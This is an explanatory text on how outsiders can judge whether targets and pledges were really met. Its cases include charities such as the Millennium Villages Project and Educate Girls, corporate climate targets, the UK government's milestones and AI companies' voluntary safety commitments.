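An outsider without millions of patient records can still do these checks roughly. Suppose a council promises to repair 90 per cent of reported potholes within a week, and two years later it reports that the share has risen from 60 per cent to 90 per cent.

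If the roads are really better, fewer cars should break down with damaged wheels or tyres. The council has no target for breakdowns, and a breakdown company counts them for its own reasons. It is best to choose the outcome before looking at the data, because someone who looks through twenty outcomes first will probably find one that supports what they already believe. The outcome also has to respond quickly enough. Road deaths matter more than burst tyres, but one council area probably has too few for a change to mean much.

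A neighbouring council with similar roads and no pothole target gives an idea of what would have happened anyway. The invented figures below are breakdowns from wheel and tyre damage per 10,000 cars:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council with the target | 50 | 42 | −8 |
| Neighbour without it | 48 | 43 | −5 |

The estimated effect is −8 − (−5) = −3, or three fewer breakdowns per 10,000 cars. Breakdowns would probably have fallen by the other five without the target, perhaps because of a mild winter. Several earlier years are worth checking too, because if breakdowns had already been falling faster in the first council, the three may only continue that trend. Several neighbours make a better comparison than one, since a single neighbour may have had problems of its own. This is a concern with the estimated effect on hospital waits, most of which came from what happened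 in Scotland.

Outsiders can also check whether the target drew staff away from other work. If the repair crews also resurface old roads, the council's contracts and spending records may show whether they did less of it. A fall from 30 miles a year to 18, while neighbouring councils resurfaced as much as before, would suggest that the council had fixed existing potholes by allowing more to form later. Drivers might still prefer quick repairs, but they would know that these had meant less resurfacing.

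When every comparable organisation has the same target, an outsider can compare those that were far from meeting it with those that were already close, as Propper and colleagues did with English hospitals. If the organisation publishes individual results, the outsider can also look at what happened to people on either side of the cutoff. If none of this is possible, outsiders can reasonably conclude that the measured part improved, but they don't know whether the rest did.

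## Separate a charity's results from what would have happened anyway

Drivers who doubt a council's pothole figures can look at the road and vote against the council. A charity's donors rarely have either check, because other people receive the service they pay for. The recipients don't elect the charity's leaders or buy the service, so a charity with a poor programme can keep raising money as long as donors believe its reports. Its results also depend on harvests, government spending and the work of other charities, sometimes more than on the charity itself.

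### Output, outcome and counterfactual

Suppose a charity gives out 10,000 mosquito nets in a district where 30 per cent of children have malaria. The nets are its output, meaning the goods or services it delivers. Two years later, 20 per cent of children have malaria. That rate is an outcome, the state of affairs the work was supposed to change. The counterfactual is the rate the district would have had without the nets. Nobody can observe it, but if malaria fell from 30 to 24 per cent in similar districts that received no nets, 24 per cent is a reasonable estimate. Then:

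effect = outcome with the charity − estimated outcome without it = 20 − 24 = −4 percentage points

A charity that compared only before and after would claim the whole fall of ten points.

Whether the charity met its target doesn't show how much difference it made. If it had promised to bring malaria down to 25 per cent, the district would probably have reached that level without any nets. The charity would have missed a target of 15 per cent, even though four fewer children in every hundred had malaria because of its work.

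### The Millennium Villages Project

In 2005 the economist Jeffrey Sachs and colleagues at Columbia University's Earth Institute started the Millennium Villages Project. They wanted to show that rural African villages could reach the Millennium Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health and education that governments had set for 2015. Project staff subsidised fertiliser and seed, built schools and clinics, gave out bednets and paid community health workers. By the end of 2006 they were working at 14 sites in ten countries.

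The project's targets were mostly clear. In *The Millennium Villages Project*, Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018) list 40 outcomes, 31 of them with targets. These included immunising at least 90 per cent of one-year-olds against measles and cutting deaths of children under five to a third of their 1990 level. But the original design followed only the project villages. The planners had decided against a controlled experiment, partly because of its cost and the ethics of withholding help.

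The Millennium Villages Project's first public report, in 2010, compared the villages before and after three years of work and called the differences the project's impact. *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2010) objected that this gave the project credit for changes that were also happening in the surrounding areas. Clemens and Demombynes compared the sites in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria with those areas and got "much more modest estimates". They did not claim that their own comparison was rigorous, because project staff had chosen the sites by judgement and nobody had collected baseline data elsewhere. A village picked for its keen local leaders might have improved faster than its neighbours even without the project.

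In 2012 the project's researchers published a comparison in *The Lancet*, reporting that deaths of young children had fallen by 7.8 per cent a year in the villages, against 2.6 per cent in rural areas nationally. *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*, by Demombynes and Espen Beer Prydz, called this the Lancet paper's key result. The village figure covered the project's first three years, but the national figure was an average over ten. If national mortality had fallen by 1 per cent a year for seven years and then by 6 per cent a year for three, the ten-year average would be only 2.5 per cent, and most of the villages' apparent advantage would come from the choice of years.

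After critics wrote to the journal, the lead author, Paul Pronyk, withdrew the national comparison because the periods did not match, and recalculated the villages' rate. Straight Statistics blamed "faulty arithmetic and poor comparators" in *Development gurus forced to eat humble pie*. The paper had also compared the villages with matched sites and found 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, according to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. Pronyk did not withdraw that finding, but Mitchell and colleagues note that the paper never clearly explained how the sites were matched.

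### Missing the target and still doing good

For the final evaluation, Mitchell and colleagues had to build a comparison group ten years late. They studied the core villages at ten sites and looked for similar villages nearby, using geography and, in seven countries, health and wealth surveys from 2006 or earlier. The comparison villages had to be at least 10 kilometres away, so that the project was less likely to have affected them. To prevent anyone from picking villages that would favour a particular result, they registered the method in advance and based the final random selection on a Nasdaq share index value that was not yet known. They surveyed both groups in 2015.

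Averaged across the sites, the project had met 10 of its 31 targets and missed 16, and the other five results were too uncertain to call. Yet on 30 of the 40 outcomes the project villages were clearly better off than the comparison villages, and on none were they clearly worse off. Four of the outcomes show how little the two verdicts have to do with each other:

| Outcome in 2015 | Target | Project villages | Comparison villages |
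|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women tested for HIV | At least 90% | 95% | 67% |
| Farming households using mineral fertiliser | At least 80% | 66% | 33% |
| Gross attendance at primary school | At least 90% | 124% | 116% |
| Households with a mobile phone | At least 80% | 72% | 69% |

The project met its target for HIV testing and probably caused much of the result. It missed its fertiliser target by 14 points, although twice as many farming households used fertiliser there as in the comparison villages. A donor who checked only whether targets were met would rate fertiliser the same as mobile phones, where the project missed its target and made no clear difference.

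For gross school attendance, by contrast, the project villages easily passed the target, but so did villages that had no project, and the gap between them was within the margin of error. (The gross rate can exceed 100 per cent because it counts pupils of any age against the number of children of primary age.) The comparison villages also reached the targets for breastfeeding and for at least one antenatal visit. For the balance of girls and boys in primary school, the comparison villages' average was inside the target range and the project villages' average was outside it.

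The most valuable effect was probably on child deaths, which were lower by 23 per 1,000 births, with a plausible range of 6 to 40. The most disappointing result was that 60 per cent of people in both groups lived on less than $1.25 a day, although households in the project villages owned more assets.

These estimates are better than anything available in 2012, but they depend on the two groups having been alike in 2005. The three countries with the largest estimated effects, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, were the ones where Mitchell and colleagues could match villages only on geography, so part of those effects may come from poor matches. Nobody could match villages on local enthusiasm, which had helped to decide where the project went. Sachs co-wrote the evaluation, though an outside research centre checked the survey work.

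A programme can also have a real effect and still cost too much. Stanford Medicine's *A look at the Millennium Villages Project* (2018) put the project's cost at about $600 million and quoted a more cautious outside expert, Bendavid, who saw the clearest benefits in maternal health. The evaluation could not establish value for money because it had no spending figures for the comparison villages.

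### The Educate Girls bond

The designers of the Educate Girls bond planned a comparison before the work began. In a development impact bond, an investor pays for a charity's programme in advance, and a donor repays the investor with a return if an evaluator finds that the programme achieved agreed results. Educate Girls is an Indian charity whose volunteers persuade families to send their daughters to school and help teach basic reading and maths. In 2015 the UBS Optimus Foundation provided $270,000 for three years of this work in one district of Rajasthan. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to pay for the results, and IDinsight, a nonprofit evaluation firm, measured them.

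About 80 per cent of the payment depended on learning and 20 per cent on enrolment. The more Educate Girls achieved, the more the investor would get back. Devex's *A look inside the Educate Girls development impact bond* reports that first-year progress was already enough to recover about 40 per cent of the investment. GPRBA's *Educate Girls India* says the investor would share part of the payment with Educate Girls, so the charity also had money at stake.

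Kitzmüller, McManus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond* how IDinsight tested the learning target. IDinsight paired similar villages and randomly chose one from each pair for the programme, which gave 141 villages with it and 141 without. Because the choice was random, pupils in the other villages were a much safer guide to what would have happened without the programme than pupils in villages matched afterwards. Pupils took a short test of Hindi, maths and English. Moving from recognising letters to reading words, for example, could count as a gain of one "learning level". The target was for pupils in the programme villages to gain 5,592 more levels in total than pupils in the control villages.

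The contract used the total because, with an average, enrolling weak pupils would have counted against the charity. A girl who had never been to school might lower her class's average score, but anything she learned would add to the total.

The target was to enrol 79 per cent of eligible out-of-school girls aged 7 to 14. Educate Girls drew up the list of eligible girls, and IDinsight checked it and later verified the enrolments with head teachers and school registers. The partners decided that compiling a similar list in the control villages would cost too much.

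| By the end of | Extra learning levels | Share of learning target | Girls enrolled | Share of the final list of 837 girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,461 | 26% | 322 | 38% |
| Year 2 | 2,895 | 52% | 613 | 73% |
| Year 3 | 8,940 | 160% | 768 | 92% |

The investor got its money back with a 15 per cent return.

The learning target probably wasn't too easy, although an outsider would have some reason to suspect it was. The charity achieved 160 per cent of the target, which the partners had cut from 6,664 levels to 5,592 in the first year. But the charity would have beaten the original target by 34 per cent, and after two of the three years it had barely passed half of the reduced one. In the third year it introduced a new curriculum, taught more sessions and visited pupils who were often absent. Pupils who had been in the programme since the earlier years learned 79 per cent more that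 year than their peers in control schools.

So the teaching probably did get much better, but the 160 per cent depends as much on where the negotiators set the target as on what the pupils learned. The difference between the two groups of schools does not depend on the target. On average, pupils in the programme gained 1.08 levels more than the others, or 28 per cent more. This difference is 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' results vary), which counts as a large effect for an education programme in a developing country.

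Two features of the measurement may have inflated the learning result. First, the total included 1,221 levels gained by newly enrolled girls, for whom IDinsight had no equivalent group in the control villages. Without them the figure is 7,719, still above both the original and the reduced target. Second, Educate Girls increased its own rounds of testing from three to six in the third year, using the same kind of test that determined the payment. Some of the extra gain may therefore come from familiarity with the test. This problem is harder to dismiss, because only results from a different test could show how much.

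The evidence on enrolment is weaker, although the figure of 92 per cent sounds more impressive. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 768 girls would have gone to school anyway. Many of them later dropped out again or moved away.

Comparison with the control schools also showed that the programme's effect was about three times larger in maths and in English than in Hindi. The charity's pupils improved most in Hindi, but pupils in the control schools also did well in that subject. Without the comparison, the charity could easily have concluded that its Hindi lessons worked best.

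Evidence of this quality is expensive. According to Devex's *The Educate Girls DIB exceeded its goals*, the evaluation cost nearly as much as the $270,000 investment. The trial also doesn't show that the bond itself helped, because no villages received the same programme under an ordinary grant. *Safeena Husain on Breaking the Cycle of Illiteracy* (Slobig, 2018) quotes the Brookings Institution's conclusion that rigorous evidence comparing such bonds with other ways of paying is still lacking.

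### The overhead ratio

Donors who cannot get evidence like this often turn to a figure that they can find in most charities' accounts:

overhead ratio = spending on administration and fundraising / total spending

The overhead ratio describes how a charity divides its spending and contains no information about results, although it is easy to compare across charities and a low ratio seems to mean that more of a donation reaches the people it is for. Suppose two charities each spend £1 million on vaccinating children. The first has an overhead of 10 per cent and spends the remaining £900,000 at £45 a child, so it vaccinates 20,000 children. The second has an overhead of 25 per cent, part of which pays for a good supply manager. It spends the remaining £750,000 at £25 a child, so it vaccinates 30,000.

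The second charity looks worse on overhead but vaccinates 50% more children. That comparison still counts only the vaccinations delivered. If half of the second charity's children would have been vaccinated anyway, and none of the first's would have, the first charity made the bigger difference, by 20,000 children to 15,000. The overhead ratios would be the same in either case.

Charities that compete on their overhead ratio have a reason to spend less on accountants, staff training and data systems, or to relabel part of a manager's salary as programme spending. Donors then come to expect low figures, which puts more pressure on other charities to report them, a pattern known as the nonprofit starvation cycle. The monitoring needed to discover a failing programme is one of the easier things to cut. A very high ratio may still be a reason to investigate, as a hospital's high death rate is,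 but neither figure is proof of poor performance.

### Forecasts that a funder checked

Some funders publish a numerical forecast when they make a grant, which gives donors something better to compare. GiveWell does this and has begun to review grants two or three years later. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covered two grants, and GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a public webinar, discussed one of these again along with three more:

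| Grant | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: small payments to parents who have children vaccinated, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A supplements, Nigeria (first two years) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers at water points | About half of people use them | About a sixth |
| Against Malaria Foundation: bednets, Democratic Republic of Congo | About 25% fewer child deaths | Very close to forecast |
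| Results for Development: helping Tanzania's government supply an antibiotic | A given level of cost-effectiveness | About as forecast |

Two of the five forecasts were roughly right, one was much too low and two were much too high. These results don't show GiveWell's overall success rate, because it evaluates only some completed grants, according to its *May 2026 Updates* (2026). It chose the first two grants partly because they were large or important and could inform coming decisions.

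The vitamin A grant fell short largely because GiveWell had misjudged what would have happened without it. New data suggested that fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and that more would have received supplements without the campaigns. Surveys after the charity arrived showed high coverage, although GiveWell had doubts about how the charity conducted them. The charity could therefore have met a coverage target even though the grant saved about a fifth of the lives expected.

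In Tanzania the government already wanted to stock more of the antibiotic, amoxicillin, so stocks might have risen without the grant. The share of health facilities that had it rose from about 50 per cent in 2017 to 90 per cent in 2022. To estimate what would have happened without the grant, GiveWell looked at medicines the grant did not cover, such as paracetamol and zinc. Supplies of those rose too, but more slowly. This is only modest evidence that the grant helped, because the government may have had its own reasons to put amoxicillin first.

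The later estimates, including the 7,900 children who would otherwise have died, come from a model rather than a count. GiveWell added new information on costs and enrolment, but the model still relies on an older trial of the programme. GiveWell was therefore assessing its own work by comparing its first estimate with its second. For the Congo grant, it went further and compared deaths among children born just before and just after a net campaign reached their province.

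GiveWell publishes its assumptions and calculations, so outsiders can check some of its reasoning. It attributes the New Incentives result to a fall in the cost of enrolling a child, from an expected $40 to about $20. Halving the cost doubles the number of children that the same $17 million can reach. That alone would have raised the deaths averted from 4,300 to 8,600, which is more than enough to explain the new figure of 7,900. The charity can't take all the credit for the lower cost, because GiveWell thinks the falling value of Nigeria's currency was one of the causes.

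Published calculations also make errors easier to find, though in this case GiveWell found its own. Twelve days after publishing the first reviews, it discovered that its estimate of the deaths averted by all its funding for New Incentives, then $120 million, should have been 45,000 rather than 27,000. It also decided that using the full $120 million had been misleading, because the charity had not yet spent all of it, and replaced that figure with the $17 million grant. It explained both corrections on the page.

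Outsiders who rerun GiveWell's model with a charity's own monitoring data cannot recompute those data, so they will repeat any errors in them. Evidence Action regularly monitored how many households used its chlorine dispensers, and GiveWell had examined the written procedure and thought it understood the results. The errors in the monitoring came to light only because GiveWell was paying for a separate study in Kenya that covered some of the same areas and found much lower use. An outside team then repeated the monitoring, and GiveWell concluded that the charity's staff had departed from the procedure, probably in how they chose households and read the chlorine tests. Small errors of this kind multiply, so four that each raised the measured figure by 30 per cent would together almost triple it.

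## Follow the target to its deadline

GiveWell went back to its forecasts after two or three years and published the bad results with the good ones. Many organisations let a deadline pass without mentioning it. By then the people who announced the target may have left, and few outsiders remember exactly what the target was.

### Six things that can happen to a target

The church that promised to raise £20,000 for its roof by Christmas could end up in any of these positions:

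| Fate of the target | What the church does |
|---|---|
| Met | Raises £20,000 by Christmas |
| Missed and reported | Raises £19,000 and says so |
| Postponed | Moves the deadline to Easter |
| Redefined | Starts counting money that parishioners have promised but not paid |
| Replaced | Launches a new appeal for the roof and the organ together |
| No longer mentioned | Takes the thermometer down |

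More than one of these things can happen to the same target. Finnair, the Finnish airline, had an emissions target for 2020. Its financial statements that year didn't mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

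Organisations often have good reasons to change a target, such as finding a better measure or discovering that the baseline was wrong. The partners in the Educate Girls bond cut their learning target in the first of three years, long before anyone knew the final result. A cut in the last few months, when managers can see that they are going to miss, deserves much more suspicion. In both cases, outsiders should judge performance against the original target and report the result against the new one beside it.

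### Dropped targets and the success rate

Suppose an organisation sets 100 targets, then meets 60, misses 10 and drops 30. Its success rate is 86 per cent (60/70) if it counts only the targets with a reported result, but 60 per cent (60/100) if it also counts the dropped ones.

The organisation can raise the first figure without meeting any more targets. If it had also dropped five of the ten targets it was about to miss, it could have claimed 60 out of 65, or 92 per cent, but the second figure would still be 60 per cent.

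That second figure is the share of targets that outsiders know the organisation met. If all 30 dropped targets had also succeeded, the rate would be 90 per cent. The true rate is therefore between 60 and 90 per cent, and the organisation's claim of 86 per cent is near the top of that range.

### Corporate climate targets that ended in 2020

The best evidence on how often targets disappear comes from companies' promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. Their direct emissions that year were 2.5 billion tons, about 5 per cent of the world total. The data came from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which surveys companies every year about their emissions and targets.

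The study covered targets for emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. Each target had to run for more than three years and cover at least 80 per cent of the emissions concerned. The average promise was a cut of about 24 per cent. Jiang and colleagues then sorted the targets by what each company last told CDP:

- **Achieved:** the company reported that it had reached the target.
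- **Failed:** the company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it.
- **Disappeared:** the company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it.

The study left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, since outside business events probably explained their silence. It counted a company with several targets as having failed if the company had missed any of them. It counted a company that had met one target and dropped another as having achieved its target, so it probably understates how many targets disappeared.

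On this count, 633 companies (60.8 per cent) achieved their targets, 88 (8.5 per cent) failed and 320 (30.7 per cent) had targets that disappeared. Excluding the 320 would raise the success rate from 61 to 88 per cent.

Many of the companies in the last group were probably avoiding an admission of failure. Where the dropped target was for an absolute amount of emissions, Jiang and colleagues could compare it with the company's disclosed 2020 emissions. They found that 63.2 per cent of these companies would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320 companies in the group, about 118 would have succeeded, and the overall success rate would have been about 72 per cent. Some companies seem to have replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 per cent happened in 2020.

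Counting only admitted failures can make a poor record look excellent. In the energy sector, only two companies admitted missing their targets, but about 39 per cent had targets that disappeared.

The public heard very little about the failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed to meet their targets. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". The press covered 48 of the successes, none of the disappearances, and three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had admitted them.

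Companies that missed their targets also faced no clear penalty. Jiang and colleagues found no significant unusual movements in share prices over the three days around the release of the results. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that failed saw no significant fall overall in media sentiment or environmental ratings after the results came out, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals on the environment. However, one rating agency did give lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

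With only 88 failures in the study, a small penalty could have gone undetected, and investors could not react to failures they had not heard about. But after companies announced their 2020 targets, their environmental ratings and media sentiment improved significantly, although their share prices did not.

Two of the three failures reported in the press suggest that publicity can hurt a company. In the days around the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8 per cent and shares in FedEx by 4.2 per cent, relative to what market movements would predict. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the articles caused any of this. If they did, the companies were penalised for being honest, because the press was reporting failures they had disclosed themselves.

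### How far this applies to other pledges

The study gives outsiders good reason not to assume that an organisation kept a voluntary promise just because nobody has reported a failure. The organisation may have stopped mentioning the promise. More disclosure in general may not solve this. Companies in countries with compulsory environmental reporting had lower success rates because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when there is more pressure to meet a target, dropping it may be easier. They also raise the possibility that companies elsewhere reported success too easily.

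The question will become more important for climate targets. In *Emission Impossible*, Jones (2026) reports that 84 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

The exact figure of a third may not apply to other kinds of pledge. Companies with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, so less careful organisations may drop more. Emissions targets also run for years, and a promise due in six months is harder to forget. A few closely watched companies, such as the leading AI developers, may find it harder to drop a goal unnoticed than one manufacturer among a thousand. On the other hand, Jiang and colleagues could find the missing targets only because CDP asked the same questions every year and kept the answers, and most voluntary pledges have no such register.

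### The UK's Plan for Change

Government targets are especially at risk when the leader changes. On 5 December 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, presented the UK government's *Plan for Change* (2024), a set of milestones for the Parliament due to end by 2029. He said they would give the public "the power to hold our feet to the fire", according to the BBC's *Will Keir Starmer be able to meet his pledges?* The last column below gives the later ratings from the *Government Tracker* run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity.

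| Milestone | Measure and starting level | Promise | Rating, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living standards | Disposable income and GDP per person | "Higher" by the end of the Parliament | Appears on track |
| Homes, England | Net additional dwellings (221,070 in 2023–24) | 1.5 million over the Parliament | Appears off track |
| Infrastructure | Planning decisions on major projects | At least 150 | In progress |
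| Hospital waits, England | Patients waiting no more than 18 weeks (58.8% in July 2024) | 92% | In progress |
| Neighbourhood police, England and Wales | Additional officers and support staff in these roles | 13,000 | Appears on track |
| School readiness, England | Five-year-olds with a good level of development (67.7% in 2023–24) | 75% by 2028 | Wait and see |
| Clean power | Share of electricity from clean sources | "On track to at least 95%" by 2030 | No rating |

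Most of the milestones set a number, but the one for living standards required only an increase, which makes it much easier to meet than it sounds. The plan described the previous Parliament as the worst for living standards in modern history. Yet the BBC reports that disposable income per person grew by an average of 0.3 per cent a year in that Parliament, enough to meet the income half of the milestone. The official forecast for the new Parliament was growth of about 0.5 per cent a year.

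The clean power milestone is also weak because its target was for the country to be "on track" for 2030 by the end of the Parliament, which somebody would have to judge from a forecast.

Starmer had also promised to display progress publicly. When an MP asked about tracking in January 2025, the Cabinet Office (2025) pointed to the graphs and statistical links in the plan. In July an opponent in the Commons was still asking when the minister responsible, Pat McFadden, would start publishing a tracking dashboard. McFadden had just told MPs that wages were up and that hospital waiting lists had fallen by more than 200,000, according to Westminster Brief. The plan instead measured disposable income and the share of patients waiting no more than 18 weeks. In January 2026 another MP asked for an update on the milestones, and a minister's reply the following month again referred to the linked statistics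 (Thomas-Symonds, 2026, in *Public Sector*).

The plan's milestones were supposed to mark progress towards five "missions", but ministers came to use that word for almost anything they wanted to announce, according to the Institute for Government's *Reflecting on Keir Starmer’s premiership*. Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham succeeded him in July.

Burnham said that he was "going to work to the 2024 manifesto" and promised a new ten-year plan later in the year. This does not settle which milestones survived. The manifesto already included the promises on hospital waits, new homes and neighbourhood police, so his statement should cover those three. Its promise on clean power, "zero-carbon electricity by 2030", was stricter than the milestone. It is less clear whether he kept measures introduced in the earlier plan, such as the test for living standards.

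### How two outside trackers reached their verdicts

BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, examined the milestones soon after Starmer announced them, when there were few results to judge. For each one, it gave the latest official figure and said when the next was due. The publication schedules show that voters will not have all the results in time. The school readiness figures for 2027–28 are due in November 2028, before the next election has to take place. But regional GDP figures come out about 16 months after the end of the year they cover. The 2028 figures should arrive around April 2030, too late for anyone voting in 2029 to check whether output per person was higher in every region.

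The BBC also found a gap in the evidence on policing. It asked the Home Office how many of the 13,000 would be police officers and how many would be volunteers or support officers, but received no reply. The regular workforce figures did not show how many volunteers worked in neighbourhood roles.

Full Fact's reasons for its verdicts are more useful than the labels. It reviewed 25 prominent pledges in *What progress has Keir Starmer made on Labour's 'first steps for change'?* (2026), published four days after Starmer announced his resignation. One was to achieve the "highest sustained growth in the G7", the group of seven large rich economies. Full Fact still wasn't certain what "sustained" meant. The UK had the fastest overall growth in the group in early 2026, but the government had said it would use GDP per person, and the UK did not lead on that measure in the latest comparable figures.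 Full Fact held the government to its chosen measure and rated the pledge off track.

Fact-checkers can also rate a pledge "achieved" when it was hardly worth making. Labour promised two million more hospital appointments a year in England, and there were 5.2 million more in the first year. Full Fact rated this "achieved" but pointed out that the rise the year before was even larger. An increase of only two million would have been the smallest since the pandemic.

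One Labour pledge disappeared in much the same way as the companies' climate targets. The party had promised a new unit with 1,000 additional staff to return people with no right to stay in the country. The Home Office moved 1,000 staff to this work but decided not to set up a separate unit. Full Fact learned this through a Freedom of Information request, which uses the legal right to ask public bodies for information, and rated the pledge "not kept". Outsiders have no such right to information from most companies.

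By autumn 2026 Full Fact was following 95 pledges. It had rated 24 achieved and 6 not kept, so the government had achieved 80 per cent of the pledges with a final verdict, but only 25 per cent of the whole list. Neither percentage is a fair measure of its performance yet, because the other 65 pledges were unfinished, disputed or under review. The G7 growth pledge, rated off track in June, was one of four under review. It needs to stay on the list with its earlier rating beside it, because otherwise it would drop out of the count.

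### Keeping the record yourself

An outsider can follow a target without a team of fact-checkers, but has to start on the day it is announced by saving the exact wording and any notes on measurement. A public web archive is better than a private copy because it gives other people independent evidence of the date. Official pages may also have change logs. For example, the UK government's publication page for the Plan for Change lists a single entry, from 5 December 2024. These logs are helpful, but the organisation being judged controls them.

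The next job is to record each change with its date and the reason given. A log for the clean power target might look like this:

| Date | Wording | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | "100% clean power by 2030" | First version |
| 2024 manifesto | "Zero-carbon electricity by 2030" | None recorded |
| December 2024 | "On track to at least 95% clean power by 2030" | Starmer denied that the target had changed |
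| July 2026 | Same as December 2024 | No change |

The first three entries come from the BBC's account and the plan. The last comes from an archived copy of the web version of the UK government's *Plan for Change*, saved days before Burnham took over. Starmer's denial had some basis, because the electricity system operator defined power as clean if gas supplied less than 5 per cent of generation in a typical year. But a reader with the log can see that the earlier term, "zero-carbon", allowed no gas. The same kind of log will be useful for AI safety goals, some of which Anthropic has already revised or retired.

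The outsider should also write down a scoring rule before the results arrive, for the same reason that organisations should. Otherwise a critic can treat every postponement as a failure, and a supporter can excuse it. A simple rule for the hospital milestone would be:

1. It is met if the last monthly figure published before the next election is at least 92 per cent.
2. It is missed if that figure is lower, even at 91.9 per cent, though the size of the improvement should appear beside the verdict.
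3. If the government stops publishing the figure or changes how it counts waits, and nobody can reconstruct the original measure, the result is "not reported" and the milestone stays in the total.

The list of targets also has to stay fixed. Full Fact's list grew from 92 pledges in June to 95 in the autumn, which is sensible for a running tracker but changes the denominator of any success rate. When Burnham's ten-year plan appears, an outsider should start a second list for it and keep scoring the December 2024 milestones on the first.

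## Score AI developers' promises from public evidence

The rule for judging the hospital milestone was easy to write because the promise included a figure and a date. Most AI developers' safety promises include neither. Before scoring one, an outsider has to decide what would count as keeping it, then look for evidence in the documents that developers choose to publish.

### The promises in date order

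In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the commitments, which were in outline:

1. to "red-team" models, meaning that testers deliberately try to make them do harm;
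2. to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run it;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
6. to report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them;
7. to research risks to society;
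8. to use AI on society's greatest challenges.

Outsiders can check whether a company does some of these things, such as paying people who report flaws, but not whether it does enough, because the text sets no amounts. It also has no baseline, so a company could keep its promise to test its models by carrying on as before. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a law firm's comment on the agreement, pointed out that the companies would have tested their models anyway, and that the commitment did not specify what the tests would involve or who would run them.

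The promises also covered a narrow set of models. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company whose next model only matched GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. For the companies that joined in September, the text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish, by the next summit (Paris, February 2025), a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what thresholds it would act. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The promise to publish is easy to score because anyone can check whether a framework was public by the deadline. The promise about thresholds is much harder to score because each company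 sets its own.

Some developers already had frameworks by then. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Such frameworks tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company must put certain protections in place before releasing it. Both whether the model has reached the level and whether the protections exist can be measured. But the company cannot break this promise until a model reaches the level, and it usually runs the tests that determine this itself.

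### Thirty questions about sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to score the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, which gave 480 scores. A company received one point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

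| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent. Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven got zero and none got more than two out of three. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

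The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged about 40 per cent. The companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the July signatories already did. Large AI developers probably also employ more people to write safety documents, which raises their scores under this method.

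Two of the researchers scored everything separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and all four researchers settled the other 117 together. This agreement is weaker than it sounds. Companies earned about half of the available points, so two people who guessed at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The scorers got roughly halfway from guessing to perfect agreement:

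(0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.5

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The disagreement affects how far readers can trust the ranking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft finished with 25, 24, 23 and 22 points, so one disputed indicator could have tied two adjacent companies.

### From a sentence to a score

The seventh commitment shows how much the scorers had to decide for themselves. In it, companies commit to "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children" and to managing AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues turned the four quoted phrases into four indicators. Meta's results were:

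| Indicator | Meta's score |
|---|---|
| Empowers its trust and safety teams | 0 |
| Advances AI safety research | 1 |
| Advances privacy | 1 |
| Protects children | 1 |

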